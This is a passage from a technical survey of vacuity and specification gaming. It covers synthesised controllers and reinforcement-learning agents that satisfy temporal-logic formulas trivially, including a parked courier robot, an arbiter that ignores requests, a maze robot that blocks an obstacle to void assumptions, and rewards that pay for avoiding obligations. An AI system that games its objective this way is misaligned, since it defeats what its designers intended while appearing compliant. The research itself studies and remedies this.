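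Deleting the robot's rules, as Chechik and colleagues do, would not reveal the inactivity either. A robot without rules might move at random and hit somebody, so the environment alone does not guarantee G ¬collision. The formula is true because the parked robot stays still.

Coverage checking comes closer. Ball and Kupferman describe it as the counterpart of vacuity checking. The tool changes the system instead of the formula and looks for changes that leave the specification satisfied. If we change which steps of the parked robot's run carry the label deliver, G ¬collision stays true, which shows that the clause places no requirement on deliveries. The check gives the same result for a robot that delivers every parcel, so it can show the designer what her specification leaves out, but not whether the robot does it anyway.

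## Do automatically built controllers choose the trivial solution?

Automatically built controllers can choose the trivial solution, and in one set of published experiments the standard algorithm did so every time such a solution existed. Vacuity checks examine an existing system, usually built by someone who had its purpose in mind. In reactive synthesis, a program builds the system, and the formula is the only information it has about what the designer wants.

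The designer first divides the propositions into inputs, which the environment sets, and outputs, which the controller sets. The synthesis tool then looks for a finite-state controller that makes the formula true for every possible sequence of inputs. If no such controller exists, the tool reports that the formula is unrealizable. If many exist, all are correct, and which one the designer gets depends on how the tool searches.

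Which trivial solutions are available depends partly on which variables are inputs and which are outputs. In G(request → F grant), the requests are inputs. No controller can stop them from arriving, so none can satisfy the formula by making G ¬request true. In the courier's G(pickup → F deliver), pickup is an output. A controller with a single state, in which every output is false and the robot never moves, satisfies the whole courier specification as long as nobody can walk into a stationary robot. No controller has fewer than one state, so a tool that searches for the smallest controller may well return this one.

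### An arbiter that ignores requests

Bloem, Chockler and colleagues (2021), in *Vacuity in synthesis*, gave their synthesis tool PARTY a specification for an arbiter with two clients:

$$G(r_1 \to F g_1)\ \wedge\ G(r_2 \to F g_2)\ \wedge\ G\,\neg(g_1 \wedge g_2)$$

Each request r must eventually lead to the matching grant g, and the arbiter must never give both grants at once. A controller with one state can't do this because its outputs never change. At least one client never gets a grant, so the environment can violate the formula by letting that client make a request. The smallest arbiter that PARTY found has two states, each granting the bus to a different client, and it alternates between them forever regardless of the requests.

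This arbiter satisfies G F g₁ and G F g₂, so it satisfies its specification vacuously. Every client that requests the bus soon gets it, so whether the vacuity is a fault depends on what the designer wanted, as it did for the traffic light on a fixed cycle. Bloem and colleagues think a designer who mentions requests probably expects the grants to depend on them. They conjecture that a controller that satisfies its formula non-vacuously is likely to be closer to what the designer wanted.

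Their method therefore makes the absence of vacuity part of the problem that the tool has to solve. It looks for a controller M such that

$$(M \models A\varphi)\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{\psi}\big(M \models E\,\neg\varphi[\psi \leftarrow \bot]\big)$$

Here A means "on every run", E means "on at least one run", and ⊥ is the most demanding value for the part ψ. The first condition is ordinary synthesis. The others require an interesting witness for each proposition in the formula. An LTL formula can't express them because it has to hold on every run, while a witness only has to exist on one.

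For the arbiter, the condition for g₁ requires a run on which client 1 makes a request. The environment is free to send requests, so every controller has such a run and the condition excludes nothing. The condition for r₁ requires a run on which the grants to client 1 eventually stop, which rules out the alternating arbiter. For the courier, the condition for deliver requires a run with a pickup. Because pickup is an output, this condition excludes the parked robot. It excludes little else, since a robot that delivers one parcel on one possible run and stays at the dock on all the others would pass.

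PARTY fixes a maximum number of controller states and gives all the conditions to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy them. For the "every run" condition, it first builds an automaton that recognizes violations of the formula. A run violates the formula if it can take the automaton through certain marked states infinitely often. The solver must assign a number to every reachable combination of controller state and automaton state, so that the number never falls between steps and always rises on leaving a marked state. A loop through a marked state would have to end on a higher number than it started with, which is impossible because it ends at the combination where it began. The solver can therefore succeed only if no run violates the formula.

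Bloem and colleagues reversed this scheme for the witness conditions. The solver selects a path, and the number must fall at every step until the path reaches a marked state of an automaton that recognizes witnesses. The number can't fall forever, so the path must keep reaching marked states, which makes it a witness.

### How much less vacuous can a controller be?

With the witness conditions added, PARTY produced an arbiter that stops granting to client 1 on some runs and to client 2 on others, so it satisfies the specification non-vacuously. But if neither client ever makes a request, it still keeps granting the bus to client 2. A yes-or-no vacuity test cannot detect these unnecessary grants, so Bloem and colleagues defined a way to compare controllers.

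One controller is less vacuous than another if it produces an interesting witness on every input sequence where the other does, and on at least one more. The comparison is made separately for each part of the formula. This is a partial order, so some pairs of controllers cannot be ranked. The tool can start from any controller and repeatedly search for a less vacuous one within a size limit. With a limit of four states, it found an arbiter that eventually stops giving grants to a client if that client stops making requests. A proof shows that no arbiter of any size is less vacuous than this one with respect to the two requests.

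Other specifications have no single best controller. Suppose a request at the first step requires two grants at the next, and the controller must give at least one of them even without a request. When no request arrives, the controller can withhold either grant to show that it depends on the request, but it can't withhold both. The two resulting controllers are each as non-vacuous as possible, and neither is better than the other.

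Sometimes the search has no end at all. Consider

$$(G\ \text{request}) \to F\ \text{grant}$$

which requires a grant only if the request stays on forever. A controller can't see the future, so it has to choose how long to wait before granting. If it waits ten steps, it avoids an unnecessary grant whenever the request disappears within ten steps. Waiting eleven steps avoids a few more, and so on without limit. Each controller in this chain is less vacuous than the last and needs more memory. Most designers would not consider it an improvement, because all it does better is delay. The order measures how much the trigger matters, which is only sometimes a measure of quality.

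Bloem and colleagues tested whether their tool could make up for missing parts of a specification, because they could not directly test whether it came closer to a designer's intent. They took complete specifications of three kinds of arbiter, deleted some clauses, and ran non-vacuous synthesis on the rest. In all three cases, the tool produced a controller that satisfied the original specification. This took one step for one arbiter, and three and four steps for the others.

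This is encouraging, but the test suited the method. The clauses deleted from one arbiter's specification explicitly prohibited unnecessary grants, and the gaps in the other two specifications also allowed such grants. A preference for controllers whose grants depend on requests fills these gaps, but it would not help with a missing deadline, for example. Bloem and colleagues say that recovery is not guaranteed in general.

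Their method also takes longer on average than ordinary synthesis. On a benchmark of 164 specifications, with a one-hour limit for each, 85 turned out to be realizable, and non-vacuous synthesis ran out of time on three that ordinary synthesis had solved.

### Winning by breaking the environment's assumptions

Few useful controllers can do their job in every conceivable environment, so designers usually write specifications of the form assumptions → guarantees. The assumptions describe how the environment will behave, and the controller must meet the guarantees only if every assumption holds. If the controller can make the environment violate an assumption, it can satisfy the specification without meeting any guarantee. This is antecedent avoidance with the assumptions as the antecedent, and it can happen even when they mention only inputs, which the controller does not set directly.

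Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a football coach who promises to win a match provided that none of the players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. They also give a small formal example:

$$\big(GF\,r \wedge G(r \to X(\neg r\ W\ g))\big) \to G(r \to X g)$$

W is a weaker version of "until" that also allows the event never to happen. The specification assumes that the environment makes requests infinitely often, and that after a request it makes no further request until it gets a grant. The guarantee is a grant one step after each request. If the controller never gives a grant, the environment must either stay silent forever after its first request, which breaks the first assumption, or make another request, which breaks the second. In both cases the implication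 from assumptions to guarantee is true, so the controller satisfies its specification without ever giving a grant.

Much of the work on this problem concerns the GR(1) fragment of LTL. The name is short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, and the assumptions and guarantees each consist of initial conditions, rules about single steps, and goals to reach infinitely often. At its core is the formula

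$$(GF\,p_1 \wedge \dots \wedge GF\,p_m) \to (GF\,q_1 \wedge \dots \wedge GF\,q_n)$$

for which a tool can build a controller in time quadratic in the number of states, whereas synthesis for full LTL takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula.

GR(1) tools usually treat the implication from assumptions to guarantees more strictly than classical logic does. The controller must not break a safety guarantee before the environment has broken a safety assumption. This rules out the trick in the example above, because a missing grant violates the guarantee at a specific step. But the trick still works if the guarantee is G(r → F g), because the grant could always come later, so there is no step at which the controller has already broken the guarantee.

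### A robot that stands in the way

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show what this loophole can do to a robot. The robot shares a maze of six cells with a moving obstacle:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | robot's goal | | obstacle's goal |
| **Bottom** | obstacle's start and goal | | robot's start and goal |

Walls separate the top and bottom cells on the left and right, so the robot and the obstacle can change rows only in the middle column. In each round the obstacle moves first, then the robot. Each can move at most one cell and never into an occupied one. The robot must visit both of its goals infinitely often. It couldn't do this if the obstacle stopped in the middle column for good, so the designer assumes that the obstacle visits both of its own goals infinitely often.

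In the intended solution, the robot and the obstacle take turns. The robot waits in its corner until the obstacle reaches the top row, then moves to the bottom middle cell and waits there until the obstacle reaches the top right corner. The middle column is now free, so the robot goes up and then left to its goal. Both return by the same procedure in reverse.

The synthesis tool slugs found a different strategy. If the obstacle enters the middle column, the robot waits, as intended, until the obstacle has gone up to the top row. The robot then crosses to the bottom left corner, which is one of the obstacle's goals, and stays there forever, so the obstacle can never visit it again. If the obstacle doesn't set off at once, the robot parks in the middle column and blocks the only way up. Either way, the assumption fails, so the robot satisfies its specification without ever visiting the top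 left corner.

A vacuity check would detect this because the strategy from slugs still satisfies the specification when one of the robot's goals is replaced with false. The changed specification requires only that the assumptions fail on every run.

Majumdar and colleagues exclude such strategies by requiring the controller to be non-conflicting. After any finite stretch of play, the environment must still have some way to continue that satisfies its assumptions. If L is the set of runs that the controller allows and A is the set of runs on which the environment reaches its goals infinitely often, the condition is

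$$\text{pfx}(L) = \text{pfx}(L \cap A)$$

where pfx gives all the finite openings of a set of runs. Like the witness conditions, this can't be an extra clause in the LTL formula. Removing runs from a controller never makes an LTL formula false, but it can remove the environment's only way to reach its goals.

The standard algorithm for GR(1) works backwards from the controller's goals. It collects positions from which the controller can force progress towards a goal, and positions from which it can keep the environment away from one of the environment's goals. It includes the second kind because a robot may have to wait for an obstacle to move, and if the obstacle never moves, the assumption fails and the robot no longer has to reach its goal. But the algorithm can give the same rank to a position where the robot is waiting for the obstacle to move and one where the robot has permanently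 blocked it, so a strategy built from the ranks does not distinguish between them.

The new algorithm accepts a waiting position only if some continuation still leads towards the controller's goal, and the controller's own moves must follow such a route. A robot that stays in the bottom left corner forever follows no such route, so the algorithm rejects that strategy and returns the intended one. If the controller could reach all its goals while the environment missed one of its own, the method first adds that environment goal to the controller's guarantees. The asymptotic running time is unchanged.

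Majumdar and colleagues tested both algorithms on larger versions of the maze. They also tried a variant in which blocking was impossible because the obstacle could take two steps per round and jump over the robot. The table shows how many states the resulting controllers had for three of the five sizes.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm | Standard algorithm, blocking impossible |
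|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 | 46 | 35 |
| 3 × 20 | 64 | 5,799 | 3,926 |
| 63 × 2 | 397 | 14,259 | 4,938 |

In all five original mazes, the standard algorithm returned a controller that blocked the obstacle. When blocking was impossible, it returned much larger controllers that visited the goals. The large difference in size is unsurprising, because standing in a doorway takes far less planning than visiting twenty goals in turn. The five mazes were all versions of one that the researchers had designed to exhibit the problem, so the result tells us little about how often a typical specification would produce a blocking controller.

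The non-conflicting controller still relies on the environment being able to take whichever route remains open. If the obstacle in the small maze had to return to the bottom left corner to recharge before going to the top right, the robot waiting in the bottom middle cell would be in its way.

### Finding the loophole before building the controller

A designer can also look for the problem in the specification. Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, add the impossible goal G F false to the guarantees and ask which positions the controller can still win from. Since the goal is impossible, the controller can win from these positions only by making an assumption fail. This applies the replacement test to all possible controllers at once.

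In their example, two robots share a workspace, and the designer assumes that the second robot will eventually move out of the way if the two are next to each other and the first stays put. The test found positions where the first robot could trap the second, making it violate the assumption because it could not move. Ehlers and Raman changed the assumption so that it also counted as satisfied when the robot was in the top row. The specification remained realizable, and the controller could no longer force a violation from any position.

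They also describe a delivery robot that resembles the courier. It must never hit an obstacle, and when it receives the input "moveit", it must eventually visit a certain region. The environment may send "moveit" only if the robot reported "ready" in the previous round, so the designer has given the controller a way to prevent this input. If the robot never reports "ready", it never gets any work, and no assumption has to fail.

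In the robot's specification, the designer had forgotten to require that "ready" be true infinitely often. Two analyses pointed to this mistake. The first, borrowed from hardware testing, fixes one output at false and tests whether the specification is still realizable. This specification was realizable even with "ready" permanently false. The second showed that the robot could tolerate five errors in its movements, although the designer would have expected only one because the region is so close to the obstacle. Adding the missing guarantee reduced the tolerance to one error.

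### Other ways to discourage a trivial win

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues trace the problem to the implication, which is false only when the assumptions hold and the guarantees fail. A controller that meets its guarantees under valid assumptions therefore satisfies it no better than one that violates both. They argue that, besides being correct, a good controller should try to keep its guarantees even when assumptions fail, keep trying when it can't be sure of success, and help the environment satisfy the assumptions, or at least allow it to. The remedies they survey address different goals among these.

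| Remedy | What changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strict implication | The controller may not break a safety guarantee before the environment breaks a safety assumption. | The controller can still postpone an "eventually" forever. |
| Assumption compatibility | The designer checks that the environment can meet its assumptions whatever the controller does. | The condition is so strong that the small maze fails it. |
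| Robust synthesis | Small violations of the assumptions may lead only to small violations of the guarantees. | The tool plans for the worst case, so the controller may do less than it could in a friendlier environment. |
| Quantitative synthesis | The tool minimizes a cost, such as the number of unrequested grants. | The designer has to find costs that capture what is desirable. |
| Assume-guarantee synthesis | The tool builds both components so that each works with any replacement that meets its own specification. | There may be no solution even if two components could work together. |
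| Rational synthesis | The tool proposes a strategy to every component, chosen so that none would gain by changing its own. | The controller may fail if another component changes its strategy anyway. |

Robust and quantitative synthesis mainly improve how the controller behaves after an assumption has failed. They discourage it from violating the assumption only if meeting its guarantees scores higher. Assume-guarantee and rational synthesis address cooperation directly, but they require the tool to plan for the environment as well. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues concluded that none of the approaches met all their goals. The non-conflicting algorithm, published five years later, is a modest answer to the cooperation problem. It leaves the environment's strategy open and only requires that the controller never prevent the environment from satisfying its assumptions.

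### What carries over to a learning agent

Synthesis tools and learning algorithms search for anything that satisfies the formula, unlike the engineers who designed IBM's circuits. If the objective contains only the formula, it doesn't favour a working controller over a parked one, so other features of the search determine which is chosen. In bounded synthesis the number of states matters, and in the maze the choice depended on how the algorithm ranked positions. In learning, it depends on different factors, such as how the algorithm explores and how likely each behaviour is to succeed. The synthesis results therefore show that a search can select trivial solutions, but not how often learning will.

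The environment is also modelled differently. A synthesised controller has to satisfy the specification for every permitted sequence of inputs, so the tool would reject a working courier that could collide with someone on a single improbable run. In a Markov decision process, that run would only slightly lower the courier's probability of satisfying the specification, because the environment behaves randomly rather than adversarially. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues note that the best strategy against random behaviour may lose to an adversary.

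Non-conflictingness concerns what the environment could still do after every possible opening. The tools described here can check this on the full graph of positions because they work from a complete model. An agent that learns by trial and error sees only the runs it produces, so it can't conclude from a thousand runs without a pickup that no pickup was possible.

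## Why does satisfaction probability not favour the intended behaviour?

Satisfaction probability measures only how often a policy satisfies the formula. Every policy that always satisfies it gets the same score, whether or not it does the intended work. If the work carries even a small risk of violating a clause, a policy that avoids the work scores higher than one that does it.

### Policies that tie

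An objective that maximizes satisfaction probability ranks policies only by how likely they are to satisfy the formula. If some policy satisfies it with probability 1, then all policies that do so are equally optimal, and no others are optimal. In a building where collisions never happen, the courier's optimal policies include delivering every parcel, delivering one and stopping, never leaving the dock, and any random mixture of these.

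Policies can have the same satisfaction probability even when the formula requires the agent to reach a target. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a slippery version of FrozenLake, in which the robot moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slides to each side with probability 0.1. Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems, found a strategy with the highest possible probability of reaching the target. That strategy took 345 steps on average, while another with the same probability of success took 34. On stretches of ice without holes, a strategy can wander almost at random and still be optimal, because wandering takes time but does not lower the chance of arriving.

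A learning agent's reward produces the same ties. For tasks of a fixed length H, Jothimurugan and colleagues describe a simple reward that represents the formula faithfully. It gives 1 after H steps if the run satisfies the formula, and 0 otherwise. The expected value of this sparse acceptance reward is the satisfaction probability. Discounting doesn't break the ties, because the reward always arrives at step H and is discounted by the same factor for every policy.

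### A policy can be optimal for two formulas

Bacchiani proves a theorem about such ties. If every trace that satisfies the formula φ_strong also satisfies the formula φ_weak, then any policy that satisfies φ_strong with probability 1 is optimal for both formulas under the sparse acceptance reward.

The policy's traces satisfy φ_strong with probability 1. Each of those traces also satisfies φ_weak, so the policy satisfies φ_weak with probability 1. No probability can exceed 1, so the policy is optimal for both formulas.

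For the courier, let φ_weak be the designer's specification and let φ_strong forbid pickups:

$$\underbrace{G\,\neg\text{pickup} \wedge G\,\neg\text{collision}}_{\varphi_{\text{strong}}} \;\Rightarrow\; \underbrace{G(\text{pickup} \to F\,\text{deliver}) \wedge G\,\neg\text{collision}}_{\varphi_{\text{weak}}}$$

The parked robot satisfies the first formula with certainty, so it is optimal for the second. A robot trained on the designer's specification can therefore learn never to pick up parcels.

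The theorem applies equally to the intended behaviour. Suppose φ_strong instead specifies everything the designer wants, including that the robot delivers every waiting parcel. A robot that satisfies φ_strong with probability 1 is also optimal for the weaker formula. Both robots therefore follow optimal policies, and the theorem does not determine which one training will produce.

The converse does not hold, since a working courier is optimal for the designer's specification but satisfies the formula that forbids pickups with probability 0. The result also requires a policy that satisfies φ_strong with certainty. If the best policy for φ_strong succeeds only 90% of the time, a different policy might satisfy φ_weak 95% of the time, and the two formulas would then have different optimal policies.

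Bacchiani uses the theorem to criticize a common experiment, in which a researcher weakens a clause, retrains the agent and compares the two policies to find out whether the clause influenced training. If both training objectives share an optimum, the policies may differ only because the two runs reached different, equally good solutions.

### Shaping preserves the tie

With a sparse reward, the agent gets no feedback until the end of a run, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns a numerical potential Φ to each state at each time step, and the agent receives the change in potential as a reward after every step. Bacchiani's version bases the potential on how close the run is to satisfying the formula.

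Over a whole run, almost all of these extra rewards cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big(\Phi(t+1,s_{t+1})-\Phi(t,s_t)\big)=\Phi(H,s_H)-\Phi(0,s_0)$$

The starting potential doesn't depend on the policy. The final potential has one value, a, if the run satisfies the formula and a lower value, b, if it doesn't. Let R be the sparse reward for satisfaction, P the satisfaction probability, and Φ₀ the average starting potential. The expected total reward is then

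$$R\,P + a\,P + b\,(1-P) - \Phi_0 \;=\; (b-\Phi_0) + (R+a-b)\,P$$

The first bracket is the same for every policy, and the second is positive. The shaped reward therefore ranks policies in the same order as satisfaction probability, including ties. Bacchiani limits this lemma to the potential-based scheme because other rewards for progress through a formula may not cancel and can change which policies are best.

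### How training settles a tie

Training still produces a policy, and the details of the learning algorithm determine which one. Bacchiani's default algorithm is Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates, called Q-values, of the total reward that will follow each action in each state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally takes a random one (ε-greedy exploration). After each step, it moves the estimate for its last action towards the reward it received plus the highest estimate for the state it reached.

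Suppose entering the mail room and staying away both have a value of 1 if the courier acts perfectly afterwards, and all estimates start at 0. No run yields more than 1, so neither estimate can rise above 1. Once the estimate for one option reaches 1, the estimate for the other can at most equal it.

Early in training, staying away has the advantage. An untrained robot that picks up a parcel will probably wander about until the run ends and score 0, whereas a robot that never enters the mail room scores 1 on its first run. The estimate for staying away therefore rises first, so the robot stays away on most runs and gets little practice at delivering. This argument rests on the update rule and a plausible guess about untrained robots, so it is not evidence of how often trained agents end up staying away.

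Path length has a similar effect. An agent that picks one of four moves at random has a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing a particular sequence of eight moves, and a 1 in 1,048,576 chance for ten. If meeting a duty takes two extra moves, random exploration is therefore one-sixteenth as likely to find a given route that meets it as a given route that avoids it. Path length can't break the tie in Bacchiani's FrozenLake example, where both routes take eight moves, but the learned policies there still differed with the reward scheme.

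The initial estimates also matter, so shaping can affect which of the tied policies an agent learns, even though it cannot remove the tie. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose initial Q-values include the potential. Shaping therefore changes where the search for an optimal policy begins, but not which policies are optimal. Bacchiani's version does slightly more, because it also widens the gap in reward between satisfying and violating runs.

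*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites earlier work on ε-greedy exploration in which the speed of learning depended on how optimistic the initial values were relative to the potential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines this in a 25 × 25 grid, using the true value of each state as its potential. If the initial estimates are slightly too low for the optimal actions, the first optimal action the agent tries in a state soon has the highest estimate there. This speeds up learning, which was the aim of the work, but when several actions are optimal, the agent tends to keep whichever one it tried first.

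### Risk turns the tie into a preference

So far, the working courier has been able to satisfy its specification with certainty. Now suppose each delivery has an independent 5% chance of ending in a collision, while the parked robot is never hit. The table compares four policies under the original specification and under one that adds F deliver, which requires at least one delivery.

| Policy | Original specification | With F deliver added |
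|---|---|---|
| Never leaves the dock | 1.00 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin each run: one parcel or none | 0.975 | 0.475 |
| Delivers one parcel, then stops | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Delivers forty parcels | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Under the original specification, parking is the best of the four. A delivery adds risk but nothing to the score. If the robot carries one parcel on a fraction q of its runs and otherwise stays at the dock, it scores

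$$P_{\text{sat}} = 1 - 0.05\,q$$

so every bit of work lowers the score. Making the robot more careful reduces the loss but doesn't reverse the ranking. With a collision risk of one in a million, parking still scores higher. In practice, a learning agent would hardly notice so small a difference: over 10,000 deliveries it would have a 99% chance of never seeing a collision. The choice would again depend on initial values and exploration.

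Adding F deliver gives the parked robot a score of 0 and leaves the robot that carries one parcel at 0.95. This removes the incentive to do nothing but still favours doing very little. A robot that empties the mail room succeeds only if it avoids a collision forty times in a row, which has probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13. The highest-scoring of the four policies is now the one that delivers only one of the forty parcels.

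### When every clause is a prohibition

The incentive to do nothing is strongest when the specification contains only prohibitions. Acting can then lower the satisfaction probability, but there is no obligation that it could help fulfil. If an idle machine is certain to violate no prohibition, idling is therefore optimal, because no working policy can achieve a higher probability.

*Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) includes a small example of such a specification. An agent has to send a packet from one computer to another without interference. On one route a hacker reads every packet, and on the other a hacker steals the packet with probability p. The formula is G s, "always be safe". Maximising the probability of satisfying it correctly selects the second route, which satisfies it with probability 1 − p. The formula doesn't mention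 delivery, which causes no trouble because both available policies send the packet. If the agent could also keep the packet, that option would satisfy G s with probability 1 and would be selected instead.

Idleness is unsafe when the environment can cause a violation on its own, as when an unattended pole falls over. The water tank in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) is another example. Bacchiani's specification for a version of it forbids the tank from overflowing or running too low, and requires the controller to keep each new valve setting for a minimum time. According to Bacchiani, the tank's dynamics force the controller to change the setting, so it can't avoid the minimum-time requirement by never switching.

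Moving obstacles can have the same effect. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a grid world in which an agent must never occupy the same square as an adversary, and the adversaries move at random. A stationary agent may simply be in the way. For the courier, suppose the dock is in a corridor and somebody walks into the parked robot with probability 0.001 at each step. Over a run of 100 steps, parking then satisfies G ¬collision with probability

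$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$$

If the robot that delivers one parcel still scores 0.95 over the whole run, it now has the better score.

Even so, the objective favours the safest behaviour, which may be to park somewhere with fewer hazards. In one task from *Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP* (2019), an agent must leave a room through one corner without touching eight randomly moving objects. The task's designers found that some collisions were unavoidable, so they made the other three corners into safety zones, where any object that enters disappears. An agent that only had to avoid collisions could drive into one of these zones and stay there. The designers discourage this by rewarding the agent for getting closer to the exit and slightly penalising it for stopping.

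### Does a second objective help?

A natural remedy is to use a second objective to choose among the policies most likely to satisfy the formula, though the effect depends on what that objective measures.

Minimizing the expected number of steps can help when the formula already requires the work. For the slippery lake, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues do this among the strategies with the highest probability of reaching the target. Their method first removes every action that no such strategy would use. The robot could still circle forever using the remaining actions, because an action can preserve its chance of arriving without bringing it nearer. Minimizing the number of steps to the target rules out this circling. For a courier whose specification includes F deliver, the same method would select the quickest first delivery among the safest.

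Without F deliver, minimizing cost favours the parked robot even more. Voloshin and colleagues look for the lowest-cost policy among those most likely to satisfy the formula, where the cost might be time, energy or effort. They count the cost only over runs that satisfy the formula, and assume that every action, including parking, has a positive cost. But if a step at the dock costs 1 unit and a step in the corridor costs 3, parking costs less than working. In a building without collisions, parking and delivering are equally likely to satisfy the formula, so minimizing cost selects parking. Voloshin and colleagues assume that the formula describes the whole task and deliberately keep the cost separate from the task, so the cost cannot make up for a requirement missing from the formula.

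Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, reward efficiency more directly. They note that a previous method gives the same return to every policy that eventually satisfies F a, however long it takes. They instead discount every time step, so that earlier satisfaction earns more, and accept that the satisfaction probability may fall slightly. How far it falls depends on the environment. Take the tutorial example from Jothimurugan and colleagues, with its risky action and its waiting state, and let ε be the chance of moving on from the waiting state at each step. If each later step at the goal pays 1, discounted by a factor γ per step, waiting has the higher return only if

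$$\varepsilon > \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

For γ = 0.99, ε must be at least slightly over 1%. Below that, the action that fails half the time scores higher under the discounted objective than the one that always succeeds eventually. A preference for speed doesn't help the working courier either, because the parked robot has no outstanding tasks and therefore no delay to shorten.

A second objective could instead reward the agent for doing the task. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues also study how to maximize average reward among the strategies with the highest probability of staying safe. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly seeks the highest task return an agent can achieve without leaving a safe set of states. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, seek the highest reward among policies with zero safety cost. They observe that existing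 methods can struggle to reach high safety without losing much task performance. Each update in their algorithm therefore requires only a fixed fraction of the largest available safety improvement, which leaves room to improve the reward.

If the courier has a slow route with no collision risk, a payment per parcel breaks the tie in favour of delivering. If every route carries some risk, the payment has no effect, however large it is. Every policy that delivers parcels then scores below 1 on the first objective and is excluded, so the second objective ranks only policies that never deliver anything.

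Relaxing the first objective allows some risk. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2021) sets a lower bound on the probability of satisfying a signal temporal logic formula and minimizes cost subject to that bound. With a bound of 0.9, the courier is allowed to deliver, but parking still minimizes cost. Maximizing deliveries under the same bound does make the courier deliver. If it carries the same number of parcels on every run, it could carry two, since 0.95² is just above 0.9.

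The robot could deliver more parcels by varying its behaviour between runs, because the bound applies to the average over runs. Suppose it stays at the dock on 89% of runs and carries all forty parcels on the other 11%, continuing after any collision. It then satisfies the specification about 90% of the time and delivers 4.4 parcels per run on average, but the designer would probably prefer the robot that behaves the same way on every run.

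Another approach measures cost per unit of work. *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2011) minimizes the average cost between consecutive occurrences of a chosen event, and *Optimal Control of MDPs with Temporal Logic Constraints* (2013) applies this to robots that must keep returning to places under surveillance. If the chosen event is a delivery and the specification includes G F deliver, parking no longer has a low cost, because a parked courier never completes a cycle. But this requires that the courier can keep delivering forever without a collision, and with a 5% risk per delivery, the probability of that is zero for every policy.

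## How can a reward built from a formula pay for avoiding the trigger?

A reward built from a formula favours avoiding the trigger if it gives the agent something for every step on which no obligation is outstanding. An agent that triggers an obligation then loses reward until it meets that obligation, while an agent that never triggers one loses nothing. Both agents would have the same satisfaction probability. But a learner can't observe that probability directly on infinite traces, because no finite stretch of experience settles whether every request will get its grant. Learners therefore usually optimise a reward computed from an automaton, and whether the two agents still score equally depends on how that reward works.

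### An automaton that tracks what is owed

The automaton for G(request → F grant) has two states. It reads the labels of one step at a time and moves as follows:

| Current state | Labels at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing pending | a request and no grant | Pending |
| Nothing pending | anything else | Nothing pending |
| Pending | a grant | Nothing pending |
| Pending | no grant | Pending |

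The automaton starts in the accepting state, where no request is pending. It accepts an infinite trace if it visits that state infinitely often while reading the trace (the Büchi condition). If it gets stuck in the pending state, the trace contains a request that no grant ever follows, so the trace violates the formula. On the empty trace, the automaton never leaves the accepting state, so it accepts.

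During training, the learner runs the automaton alongside the environment and bases its decisions on the states of both. For the courier, pickup is the request and deliver is the grant, so the same corridor square counts as two situations, one with a delivery pending and one without. On the run where it carries one parcel, {}, {pickup}, {}, {deliver}, {}, …, a delivery is pending at steps 1 and 2 but not at step 0 or from step 3 onwards.

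### Paying for every accepting step

The simplest reward is 1 for every step in the accepting state and 0 for every other step, with a constant discount. Take a discount of 0.9, so that a reward t steps away counts for 0.9ᵗ of its value. A courier that never picks anything up earns

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.9} = 10$$

The courier that carries one parcel misses the rewards for steps 1 and 2:

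$$10 - 0.9 - 0.81 = 8.29$$

Both traces satisfy the formula, but avoiding the trigger now earns more, and the reward falls further as the courier does more work. A courier that collects a new parcel one step after each delivery and delivers it two steps later is in the accepting state on only one step in three and earns 3.69.

This reward can even rank a violation above delivering parcels. If the courier idles for fifty steps, then picks up a parcel and never delivers it, it earns 9.95, because it collects the first fifty rewards and the later ones are discounted to almost nothing. Jothimurugan and colleagues present a general result behind such failures: for some infinite-horizon specifications, no discounted reward has the right optimal policy in every environment, whatever the discount factor. They attribute this to the fact that a discounted reward depends on when something happens, while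 "eventually" only requires that it happen at some point.

An agent may also give up a good chance of satisfying the formula in order to have less outstanding. In 2023, Voloshin, Verma and Yue, in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, gave an example with two actions. Action A leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. Action B is a gamble: with probability α it leads to an accepting state that the agent never leaves, and otherwise to a dead end. A satisfies the specification with certainty and B only with probability α. Under a constant discount γ, however, B earns more whenever

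$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma} > \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \alpha > \frac{1}{1+\gamma}$$

At γ = 0.9 the threshold is about 0.53. For the courier, A means continuing to make deliveries, with a parcel outstanding half the time, and B is a gamble on never having a parcel outstanding again. The agent would accept about a 47% risk of permanent failure to avoid further deliveries.

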